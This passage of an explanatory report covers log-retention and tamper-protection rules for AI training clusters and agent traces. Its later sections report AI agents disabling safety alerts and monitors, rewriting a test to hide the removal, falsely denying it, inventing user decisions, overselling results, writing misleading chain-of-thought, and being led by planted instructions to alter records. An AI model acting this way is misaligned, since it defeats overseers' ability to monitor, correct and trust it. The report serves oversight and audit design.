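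Some logs also cost extra. In 2023, the State Department used a Microsoft log that customers on cheaper plans didn't receive to discover that intruders were reading its email. Microsoft and CISA began testing free access to more detailed logs with a few agencies in 2024 and later offered it to all agencies, according to Federal News Network.

OMB rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May 2026. Vought (2026) wrote in its replacement, M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, that the old memorandum had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that keeping vast quantities of data without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most of them. Agencies must now prioritize logs that help them monitor their networks in real time or investigate an attack afterwards.

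M-26-14 applies to systems that agencies own or operate, and to those that contractors run for them, except national security systems and some belonging to the military and intelligence agencies. It would presumably cover the Department of Energy's supercomputers, some of which train AI models, unless an exception applied. It would not cover a private developer's own cluster.

The new minimum fits the running example better than R4 does. Agencies must be able to determine which identity performed an operation, which data someone accessed, changed or destroyed, who changed privileges, and how much data an incident affected. In the example, they would have to record the 02:14 read, the number of bytes, and that the agent gained root at 02:20. Clocks must follow a traceable time source.

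Agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Analysts can use searchable data immediately, while someone may first need to copy retrievable data back from an archive. An agency can keep its logs in different places if its main security centre has ready access to them. After a suspected break-in, agencies must give logs to CISA and the FBI on request, as far as the law allows.

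The memorandum isn't entirely consistent about retention. Its minimum requirements call for six months of searchable logs, but its maturity model requires only three months at Level 3, the highest level agencies have to reach. The model doesn't require six months until Level 4, which is optional. An agency could report that it had reached the required level and still fall short of the minimum.

The integrity requirements changed more than the retention period did. For log management, Level 1 requires only that agencies store their logs. Level 2 adds encryption in storage, which keeps outsiders from reading records but doesn't stop an authorised administrator from deleting them. Level 3 is the first to require that agencies regularly hash their logs "for veracity". M-26-14 doesn't specify where agencies should keep the hashes, and hashes kept beside the logs give little protection against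 an administrator who controls both. Level 4 adds temporary access rights and requires two approvals before agencies retire old logs.

The deadlines run from the publication of CISA's more detailed guidance, which Edwards (2026), in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*, reported was released in August 2026. Agencies had 90 days from that date to submit a plan, and have 120 days to reach Level 1, 180 to reach Level 2 and 320 to reach Level 3. Regular hashing therefore becomes compulsory in the summer of 2027, more than six years after the president first ordered it.

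Private companies don't have to follow any of these requirements. But as Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* points out, NIST's general guide to log management has had no meaningful update in two decades, so M-26-14 may become a reference point for what counts as reasonable. In a lawsuit over stolen weights, a developer that kept its logs for 30 days might have to explain why it fell short of the government's six-month standard. It might also argue that no one can now expect logs to be kept for more than six months.

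### What securities law means by an unalterable record

None of these rules clearly limits what the operator may do to its own logs. US securities law does limit what a company may do to its own records, because it treats that company as a possible wrongdoer. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets out how brokers and dealers must preserve business records such as order tickets, ledgers and messages. They must keep most of these for three or six years. The rule contains an unusually precise legal definition of a record that nobody can alter, though it doesn't cover access logs as such.

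When the SEC allowed electronic storage in 1997, it required a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable" format, which at the time usually meant optical disks. In 2003 the SEC said firms could use ordinary disks if the storage system's built-in hardware and software prevented any change until the retention period ended. Passwords and approval procedures weren't enough, because they only reduced the risk that someone would overwrite a record. The two modes of Amazon's object lock differ similarly. Compliance mode stops every user from deleting a locked record before its retention period ends, while governance mode lets users with special permissions delete it.

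In 2016 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises US brokers, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for keeping records on storage that allowed them to be altered. The regulator didn't have to prove that anyone had falsified a record, because the storage method was itself the offence.

Brokers complained that the rule made them keep a second archive that served only to comply with it. Their working systems changed constantly as trades and accounts changed, so firms copied records into write-once storage and rarely looked at them again. In 2022 the SEC added an alternative. A firm may now keep records in a system that allows changes if the system also keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every modification and deletion. The trail must identify who performed each action, where applicable, protect the record's authenticity, and make it possible to recreate the original.

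If a broker records an order for 500 shares at 10:00 and an employee changes it to 5,000 at 16:00, write-once storage keeps the original and stores the correction separately. Under the alternative, the working record can show 5,000, as long as the trail identifies the employee and the time of the change and lets the firm reproduce the original order. The SEC wanted a rule that didn't depend on a particular technology, and it expected regulators to get better records from systems that firms used every day.

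The audit-trail option makes the broker's record tamper-evident rather than tamper-resistant, and only if the trail itself is secure. The rule doesn't require firms to put the trail on write-once storage or send its hashes to anyone else. An administrator who could edit both the order and the trail could make a false history look consistent. The SEC relaxed another safeguard in 2022. Firms had needed an outside party that could supply their electronic records if they refused to, but they may now appoint one of their own executives instead.

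### Having logs and being able to trust them

Critics say compliance rules reward companies more for having logs than for having trustworthy ones. The grid standard supports this criticism. An auditor can easily check that an operator has 90 days of login records, but R4 gives the auditor no reason to ask whether anyone edited them. Only one of the five areas in which M-26-14 scores agencies deals with protecting logs. The other four concern inventories, coverage, alerts and retention. However, a system's overall score can't exceed its lowest area score, so weak log protection still limits it.

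Regulators hold that logs must be usable as well as trustworthy. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) describes the guidance as focused on whether agencies can use their logs when an attack hits. An Elastic executive similarly argues in FedScoop's *Logging has entered the AI era* that stored logs are of little help in a fast investigation if analysts can't search them quickly. Elastic sells software for searching logs, so it benefits from this emphasis, but the experience with M-21-31 supports the point, because the strict rule did little good at agencies that couldn't carry it out.

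Usable logs and trustworthy logs don't always require the same measures, though. Bill Wright, then also at Elastic, proposed in 2025 that agencies stream every type of log to a central location in real time, which he thought would create "an unbroken chain of evidence", according to FedScoop. Streaming shortens the time that logs are exposed and gives investigators a copy outside the host. OMB instead allowed agencies to leave logs where they were and search them remotely. This saves money and may be just as fast for an analyst, but it doesn't protect a record if the only copy is still on the compromised machine.

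Regulators do address log integrity. NIST's high baseline requires separate copies and cryptographic protection, the European regulation requires independent monitoring of the logging system, and brokers paid fines merely for using alterable storage. But most of these rules prohibit *unauthorised* changes, such as those made by an intruder, an ordinary employee or an AI agent that exceeds its permissions. They do much less to stop a company from authorising its own administrator to remove an embarrassing record.

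This makes some sense for a power company, which regulators expect to be the victim of an attack. An AI developer could be the victim if someone steals its weights, or the responsible party if its agent breaks into another company. Only the broker rule is designed for cases where the company keeping the logs may be the responsible party, and its newer option relies heavily on the broker's own audit trail.

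The table compares the rules as they stood in November 2026. It includes M-21-31, although OMB has rescinded it, to show what changed.

| Rule | Who must comply | Events to log | Protection of logs | Minimum retention | Review | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-007-6, R4 | Grid companies | Logins, failed access, malicious code | None in R4 | 90 days | Sample or summary every 15 days at top-category sites | Over $1.5m per violation per day at most |
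| CIP-015-1 (from October 2028) | Grid companies | Network activity, chosen by risk | Against unauthorised deletion or change | Unusual activity only, until resolved | No fixed interval | Same as R4 |
| SP 800-53, high baseline | US agencies; their cloud suppliers through FedRAMP | Organisation decides | Separate copy, cryptography, limited administrators | Organisation decides | Organisation decides; weekly under FedRAMP | Loss of permission to operate |
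| NIS2 and Regulation 2024/2690 | Cloud, data-centre and other digital providers | Traffic, logins, privileged activity, changes to logging and more, where appropriate | Against unauthorised access or change; backups | Company decides | "Regularly" | Up to €10m or 2% of turnover for essential entities |
| UK Bill (not yet law) | Would add data centres from 1 MW, or 10 MW if for own use | Left to later rules | Left to later rules | Left to later rules | Left to later rules | Up to £17m or 4% of turnover |
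| CIRCIA (2024 proposal) | Larger companies in 16 sectors, and some smaller ones | No new logs | Reasonable safeguards after an incident | Two years after the latest report | None | Subpoena, then court action |
| M-21-31 (rescinded) | US agencies | Long list of log types | Hashes, with periodic checks | 12 months active and 18 months cold | Central monitoring | No fine |
| M-26-14 | US agencies and systems run for them | Identity, data access, privilege changes, network addresses and more | Encryption at Level 2; hashing at Level 3 | 6 months searchable, 12 retrievable | Real-time monitoring | No fine |
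| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers and dealers | Business records, not access logs | Write-once storage or a full audit trail | 3 or 6 years for most records | No fixed interval | Fines |

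## Security standards and laws for AI developers, 2024–2026

The most detailed requirements for logging access to model weights are in a non-binding research report, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Drawing on interviews with about 30 security and AI specialists, it sets out five security levels. Each level is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before and includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND calls the levels a rough guide, not a standard or a compliance regime, but at least one large developer now uses them to set its security targets.

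| Level | Attackers it should stop | What to record | Protection of the records | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Which account accessed the weights, or their storage, and when | None specified | After a breach |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate-effort attacks | Every sensitive interaction | Storage that accepts new records but no edits | Records must be available for review |
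| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Also every authorised copy of the full weights | As at SL2 | Continuous sampling by staff; automated detection of anomalies |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Also everyone who physically enters | Hardware that prevents edits | An alert for any communication outside known patterns |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nothing new | Nothing new | A second trusted person present; several people approve any data leaving an isolated network |

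At SL1, the record of the 02:14 read needs only an account and a time. An investigator would learn that something used the researcher's account, but not which checkpoint it opened or how many bytes it read.

SL2 covers much more, since RAND counts as sensitive any direct access to the weights, any access to code that can reach them, and any access to code or settings that affect the system's security. Switching off the storage server's log at 02:16 would therefore itself be recorded. The developer must also prevent stray copies of the weights or regularly search its network for them, because the main storage server's log doesn't record access to a copy that a researcher has forgotten on another machine.

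RAND asks for uneditable logs at SL2 even though its threat model for that level leaves out insiders. This makes sense, because an outside intruder may gain administrator access. The logs only have to be available for review at SL2, and staff don't have to review them regularly until SL3.

The 02:14 read would break the rules at SL3, whoever ordered it. RAND recommends that nobody, including authorised staff, have direct read access to the weights, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. Researchers use restricted software instead. One suggested design lets them run any code on the weights but limits the total output, for example to less than 1% of the weights' size per year, which is under 10 GB for a 1 TB model. RAND advises a wide safety margin, since a thief could take a compressed version or only the most useful part.

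Full copies then become rare. RAND would let at most 20 people make them, and each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. An auditor can check a few dozen approved copies a year one by one, but not thousands of routine reads. The restriction would hinder researchers, since RAND concedes that popular tools for debugging and for studying a model's internals need full access to the weights. The specialists disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people had it, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The limits apply only to people, so an agent running under a researcher's account wouldn't count toward them.

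SL4 uses hardware to protect logs. RAND's example is a one-way link to a separate network with no other connections. Staff must be able to explain every kind of communication with the protected system, and anything unfamiliar raises an alert. Changes to the software that controls access to the weights must be delayed (by at least 24 hours in RAND's example) so that an intruder with several stolen accounts can't propose and approve a change overnight.

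SL5 adds no new logging measure. It relies on isolation and supervision, and caps the data leaving an isolated network at 50 GB a month. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach this level.

None of these measures gives anyone outside the developer a copy of the access records, so a developer could meet every logging requirement and still be the only party able to produce the log. RAND does call for outside security reviews from SL2 onwards and, at SL4, for staff to know how to report suspicious access to the FBI if a senior manager is involved. But its subject is theft, in which the developer is the victim.

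### Stolen methods and altered models

Model weights are large files in known places, whereas a developer's research methods are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's security levels to these methods. At the third level, administrators get temporary rights tied to a stated reason, and the system records everything they do with those rights. Developers also divide sensitive research into compartments and log every read, write or export that crosses from one to another. Repeated copying from several compartments to one place must trigger an alert. At the fourth level, developers store security logs and access records on write-once media.

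Logs are weaker evidence of stolen training techniques than of stolen weights. An 800 GB read stands out, but a technique may fit into a short message or a conversation over lunch, which no server records. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked such human leaks as the most serious threat. The fourth level therefore includes giving each user or team a slightly different copy of a sensitive document. If a copy turns up outside the company, investigators can tell whose it was, even if nobody detected the transfer.

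An attacker may want to change a model rather than steal it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) leaves theft to RAND's work and covers sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. It calls for tamper-proof logs, write-once storage for training data, and a record of every filter or change applied to that data. The developer's logs should show who approved each model release and what testing took place. Someone independent should also confirm that the released weights match the approved checkpoint.

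Writes therefore matter as much as reads in an access log. If the agent had overwritten the checkpoint at 02:14 instead of reading it, a theft detector that counts outgoing bytes would not have flagged it.

Comparing hashes reveals such a swap in a finished model, because the approved weights have a fixed hash. This doesn't work during training, because the weights change at every step. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving the weights, the training data and other details at each step, but admit that storage would be a serious bottleneck. For a 1 TB model trained in 100,000 steps, the weights alone would take up 100 petabytes.

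An attacker can sabotage a model without access to the developer's systems by publishing malicious documents on the open web and waiting for the developer to collect them. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes. The access log would correctly show an authorised program adding ordinary data to the training set. Only a record of where each document came from would help an investigator trace the source.

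### What developers say about their own logs

OpenAI's 2024 post on its research infrastructure described two-person approvals for access to weights and a research environment that could send data only to approved internet addresses. The company reported that an outside consultancy had tested whether attackers could break in. The post didn't specify how long access records were kept or who could alter them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required stronger security for developing models with "High" capabilities and listed regular independent audits among the possible controls.

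When Anthropic introduced stricter protection for its most capable models in May 2025, it said that it required two people to authorise access to model weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Over a slow outgoing connection, a terabyte takes days or weeks to copy, which gives staff time to respond to an alert. With its rewritten scaling policy of February 2026, Anthropic published a non-binding goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development work and using AI systems to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and by other AI systems. The records would also have to be inaccessible to the AI systems they describe.

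The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL2 for models that could help substantially with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. A developer that fully met SL2 would keep uneditable records of every sensitive interaction, but the wording "roughly in line" doesn't commit Google DeepMind to that measure or any other.

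These are all the companies' own descriptions. None of the three appears to have published an outside test of whether its access logs are complete or whether its administrators could change them. The break-in test OpenAI reported doesn't establish either point, since a system can be hard to enter and still let its administrators delete records.

### Two European duties that are easy to confuse

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires security for the most capable models and logs for a different set of systems.

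The EU AI Act's logging rules cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and authorities can identify risks and monitor how the systems work in practice. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. These rules don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

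An Article 12 log for the recruitment software might show when it ranked a group of applicants and which version was running, but not who had opened the underlying model's weights during training, perhaps at another company two years earlier. A developer could comply with all three articles and still have no record of the read at 02:14.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, including the training cluster. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The preamble mentions model theft and access controls, but neither it nor Article 55 mentions access logs. The duty has applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover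 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that its security is adequate.

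The security chapter goes into far more detail than Article 55. Developers must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They must keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. Only explicitly authorised people and software may access the weights, and developers must audit those authorisations at least every six months. They must also protect against a model that tries to copy its own weights out. If weights get out, developers must report the breach to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it.

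A developer could hardly do these things without access logs. An alert about copying depends on a record of the copy, and a complete audit of authorisations would include how people had used them. But the Code doesn't specify what each record must contain, how long to keep it, or how to prevent the company's own administrators from editing it. RAND's SL2 is stricter about preventing such edits.

### American states and voluntary promises

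California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This implies keeping access logs, because a developer can't tell whether insiders have transferred weights without some record of who had access. But each developer decides what to commit to in its framework, and may redact the published version to protect its security if it keeps the full text for five years.

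Under SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident, a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If the 02:14 read were the start of a theft and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it to California, but in Europe it would have five days to report it under the Code of Practice.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The shorter deadline makes searchable records more valuable, but the act doesn't set a logging standard.

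Laws on auditing could improve access logs more than laws on publishing frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, and California passed a law on AI auditors in 2026. To judge whether a developer protects its weights, an auditor will need records of who used them. But if auditors accept a written policy and an interview with the head of security instead, developers will have little reason to improve their records.

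Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Access logs are at most implied, as something an auditor might ask to see. No court can enforce the accord if a company refuses to provide them.

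NIST's guidance is also voluntary. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), a preliminary draft from December 2025, adapts the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The framework lists results that an organisation should achieve and leaves the methods open. One of them is that systems generate log records and make them available for monitoring. The draft therefore recommends logging, but that wording does not require a record of every read of a checkpoint. NIST is also preparing versions of its SP 800-53 controls for AI systems, which Megas and colleagues describe as more focused on implementation.

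| Rule | Does it reach the training cluster? | Access logs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | No | Required for the operation of high-risk systems; absent for training |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Implied |
| Code of Practice, security chapter | Yes, for developers that sign | Implied by copying alerts and six-monthly audits |
| California SB 53 | Yes, through the developer's own framework | Implied |
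| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, through the developer's own framework | Implied |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | If the audit covers weight security | Implied |
| White House accord | If the company's controls do | Implied at most |
| NIST draft by Megas and colleagues | Yes, for organisations that choose to use it | Recommended in general terms |

### Testing one claim

Suppose a developer claims that only approved staff can copy its model weights. A year of clean logs wouldn't prove it, because someone may have been able to copy the weights and never done so. An auditor needs evidence about permissions as well as events, and could ask for:

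1. A list of every place that holds weights, including backups and old checkpoints. The auditor should then search the storage for large files that aren't on the list.
2. The current permissions for each place, exported from the storage service and the identity provider while the auditor watches. These must cover service accounts, agents, and administrators who could grant themselves access.
3. Every approval to copy weights during the year, and the storage service's own record of each read, with byte counts.
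4. Evidence that logging worked all year, such as changes to its settings, counts of lost records, and heartbeats.
5. Hashes of the log that someone outside the developer's control received at the time.

The central test is whether each full read of the weights has an approval for that account, file and time. A read without one contradicts the claim. Auditors often check a sample, which is likely to miss a single theft. A cluster as busy as Lablup's would have nearly 3,500 checkpoint events a year. If one of 3,500 reads was unapproved, an auditor who picked 300 at random would have about a 9% chance of finding it. A program can compare all 3,500 with the approvals in seconds, provided both records use the same account and file names.

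The auditor should also try to break the rule. The developer could place a dummy checkpoint in the same storage, with the same permissions, and the auditor could choose a test time without telling the people who run the log. Someone then tries to copy the file from an unapproved account, and later from an approved one. The first attempt should fail, and both should appear in the log with the right account and time. A missing entry would show that the log is incomplete. A successful test shows only that the access control and the log worked for this one route on that day.

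The agent in the running example could pass all of these checks if it used the credentials of a researcher approved to copy weights. The developer therefore has to say whether "staff" includes programs that act for employees, and give those programs their own accounts.

Storage records also miss weights copied from memory. During training, the weights are in the memory of the accelerators and their hosts, where someone with root may be able to copy them without opening a checkpoint. At SL4, RAND addresses this with confidential computing, which would keep the weights in a hardware enclave, as Custos does with its signing key. However, RAND considered the technology immature for AI chips in 2024. Without it, the auditor needs to know who can get root on the training hosts and to compare the amount of data leaving those hosts with the transfers the developer can explain.

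## AI agents as users, and the logs they write themselves

An agent that uses a researcher's credentials appears in the logs as the researcher. An investigator who relied on the storage record of the 02:14 read would therefore question the researcher, who was at home at the time.

Engineers often let agents use a researcher's keys because it's easy. The keys are already on the machine, and nobody has to work out what access the agent needs. One service account for all agents is only slightly better, since hundreds of agents on a cluster may share it at once.

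| How the agent signs in | What the storage log shows for the 02:14 read |
|---|---|
| With the researcher's credentials | The researcher |
| With a service account that all agents share | Some agent |
| With its own identity | This agent |
| With its own identity and a recorded grant | This agent, acting for this researcher, under a permission that expires at 06:00 |

### An identity for each agent

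Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommend that developers make every AI agent a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), on 30 April 2026, and CISA (2026) followed a day later. The guidance also advises operators to keep a registry of approved agents, refuse any key that isn't in it, and regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. That comparison would catch agents that somebody started and forgot.

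An agent's credentials should expire when its job ends, and it should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them. This mainly limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but it also helps with attribution. If an agent receives a 15-minute credential at 02:10, the identity provider has its own record of the request, and anyone who copies the credential at 02:20 can use it for only five more minutes. If the credential lasted a year, an investigator would have to consider everyone who could have found it during that year.

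An agent's identity still doesn't show whose work it was doing. Agents can start sub-agents, which may start others, and the operator may not see all of them. The guidance therefore prohibits agents from changing their own privileges, and from passing rights on unless the grant has an expiry time and becomes part of a recorded chain. In the running example, such a chain might look like this:

1. At 18:52 the researcher gives agent A permission to read one directory of checkpoints until 06:00.
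2. At 02:05 agent A starts agent B and gives it permission to read checkpoint 91000 until 02:30.
3. At 02:14 the storage service checks agent B's key and its grant, allows the read, and records both.

An investigator can trace the read back through agent B and agent A to the researcher, as long as the grants are stored where neither agent can write. OAuth, a common standard for delegated access to online services, has supported this kind of chain since a 2020 extension (RFC 8693) that separates impersonation from delegation. A program that impersonates a user looks exactly like the user, while a delegated credential names both the user and the program and can list earlier programs in the chain.

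The guidance recommends that agents and services authenticate each other with certificates over TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", but TLS doesn't ensure it. TLS proves to the storage service that it is talking to agent B. But it protects the messages with keys that both sides share, so, as with any message authentication code, the service can't use them to prove to an outsider that agent B sent a message. That proof would require agent B to sign each request, which the guidance recommends separately for authorised commands.

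A complete chain can also implicate people who did nothing wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical company whose purchasing agent has broad rights over contracts and payments. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Every entry in the audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. On a training cluster, malicious instructions in a file could cause agent B to copy the checkpoint elsewhere. The log would correctly name agent B and the researcher, although the instructions came from neither.

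Agent identity is still a young field. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents, in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They note that some of the principles are much easier to put into practice than others, and that systems with many interacting agents remain a research problem. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now, so a developer that lets agents open unreleased model weights has gone beyond their advice.

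### A file that the agent can edit

An investigator can use identities and grants to establish which agent read the checkpoint and under whose authority. To find out what the agent was doing, the investigator normally reads its trace, the log that the harness keeps, which often includes the model's written reasoning as well as its tool calls.

Many harnesses save the trace as an ordinary text file owned by the account running the agent. The harness and the agent's commands both run under that account, so the commands have the same rights over the file as the harness that writes it.

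Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four open-source agent systems that people run on their own machines. They chose the most popular system of each of four types (full-featured, security-focused, minimal, and wrappers that run an existing agent inside a restricted environment). In all four, the code that controls access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An ordinary operating system separates the two so that a program that goes wrong can't rewrite the rules about which files it may open. Without that separation, the agent can probably access a trace stored on the same machine. Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents, reasoning that these run in more tightly controlled environments, so the result may not apply to the agents that a large developer uses internally.

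An agent may also delete a log because someone asked it to. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company lets an agent install security patches and gives it write access to almost every file. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it and nothing in the request looks unusual. The agencies also warn that attackers can use a compromised agent to alter logs.

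### A summary is not a measurement

The storage service counts the bytes it reports, but a language model writes the "all tests passed" at the end of an agent's run and can do so whether or not any tests ran.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* estimated how often this happens in real use. The researchers collected 8,600 coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from their own work. Following a written procedure, an AI model, Claude Opus 5, listed what the agent had told the user in each session, looked for the evidence in the tool output, and decided whether a reasonable user would have been misled. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against every finding that Claude had marked as severe, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements to improve the procedure.

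They found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. To count as severe, a false claim had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as untested code going live. At that rate, a company with 1,000 sessions a day would have 18 such sessions daily. Another language model made these judgements, and the sessions were not a random sample of all use, so the figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

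In one session, an agent saved false records of a user's decisions in a file that other agents would treat as final. The user had started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and record the answers. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen calls returned an empty answer. After each call, the agent named a specific choice that the user had supposedly made. It then saved the list, and the confused user asked where the answers had come from.

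The sixteen empty results were in the same transcript as the invented decisions. The parts of a trace that software produced, such as exit codes, error messages and returned text, therefore deserve more trust than the agent's prose about them, but they can still be altered or deleted if the file that holds them isn't protected.

### Stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in text known as a chain of thought. A model may act for reasons that it didn't write down, even though the text often looks like an explanation of the action.

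*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) summarises an experiment in which researchers trained models on examples of harmful behaviour with written reasoning switched off, then switched it on for testing. The models had become harmful in a broad range of situations. Some of their reasoning contained open plans to deceive the user. Other reasoning gave harmless-sounding justifications for harmful actions, so someone who read only the reasoning could have approved the actions. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on harmful behaviour, the experiment shows that misleading reasoning is possible but not how common it is in ordinary models.

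Some of the models misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared. Their reasoning often included a description of the trigger, although nobody had trained them to include one.

The reasoning of newer models may be harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* says that OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" from earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in how well monitors can follow the model's chain of thought. OpenAI (2026) also revised the system card's section on "metagaming", its term for a model reasoning about how it is being graded, rewarded or monitored. The revised section stresses that OpenAI measures only the metagaming a model puts into words, so the count would not include cases where a model took its monitor into account without writing so.

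### What the harness leaves out

An accurate, unaltered trace can still be incomplete. In the systems that Pirch and colleagues describe, the full stream of messages normally contains every tool call, result and intermediate step. The user sees only part of that stream, depending on the software, the channel and the chosen level of detail. If a company hands over the user's version as "the agent's log", an investigator may get the final answer without the commands that led to it.

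Many harnesses also cut long tool outputs, and many replace older messages with a summary when the conversation becomes too long for the model to process. If the harness in the running example does this at 02:30, the summary might reduce the exact command from 02:14 to "evaluated checkpoint 91000". Unless the harness also saved the original messages, it would have replaced a record of an action with a model-generated description.

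Operators have good reason to trim agents' logs. The agencies point out that long reasoning and large amounts of context make the logs enormous, and that much of the content is repetitive and of little use for oversight. They recommend methods that save storage without losing critical information, but which information is critical usually becomes clear only after an incident. They also note that tools may work outside the part of the system the operator monitors, so a trace can miss what a script does, just as a gateway's session recording can.

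### Two agents that weakened their monitors

In October 2026 OpenAI published a report on two of its agents that had interfered with the systems meant to detect misbehaviour. Both were doing internal coding work.

On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' feedback on Slack, a workplace chat service, into evaluation tasks, and told it not to send anything. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, a detailed Czech account of the report, says that 82 messages later, while repairing the software, the agent applied this instruction to the automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had the alerts turned off and the list of recipients emptied. A sub-agent assigned to the repair had first advised against this as unsafe, but the main agent later overruled it.

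OpenAI lost the alerts, but the monitor kept running and saving its results. An investigator could still use those results later, though they would not help a security team stop something in progress.

In the incident of 6 October, a developer had asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to bring a method from a reference program into the developer's own code. The reference program had no monitor, so the agent removed the monitor from the developer's code. It also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that checked for its absence. Later runs of the developer's program would have produced no monitoring records, and the new test would have passed.

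The agent said the work was finished but didn't mention the monitor. When the developer asked about it, the agent replied, "No I did not remove an enabled monitor from it," according to Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them*. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called this a lie in a post quoted by The Vanguard USA. The developer could have settled the question without the agent's answer by comparing the code before and after the change.

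OpenAI did not put either case in its most serious category, and neither led to a break-in at another company, unlike the Hugging Face incident in July. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the company found that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. SMARTmania adds that another agent had explicitly told the Astra agent not to switch the monitor off, even temporarily.

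OpenAI said that it didn't yet have "a satisfying explanation" for why the models did it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company is trying to determine whether the models were merely overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring in particular. OpenAI is building tests for whether its models look for excuses to avoid being monitored, and Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* also describes that question as still under assessment. Overzealousness fits the instructions fairly well, since "don't send anything" covers alerts if read literally. It fits the false denial less well, but a model that makes false claims about finished work in other sessions could also make one here without intending to hide anything.

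Two disclosed incidents are too few to show how common such behaviour is. As a rough comparison, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents severely weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. Some put code into a project's main version without authorisation, and others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Most of these cases involved tests and code review, and many were less alarming than removing a safety monitor.

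OpenAI had also seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off, which left the company with records of the agents but not of what they had launched. In Codex, its coding tool, a monitor is harder to remove because it runs in the service that handles the model's requests, which the agent can't access. Monitoring of evaluations is easier to switch off because OpenAI doesn't require it for weaker models, so the software has to allow runs without it. The company has since set an automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It is also working on a rule that would stop any category of job that lacks a safety justification.

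### How audits affect concealment

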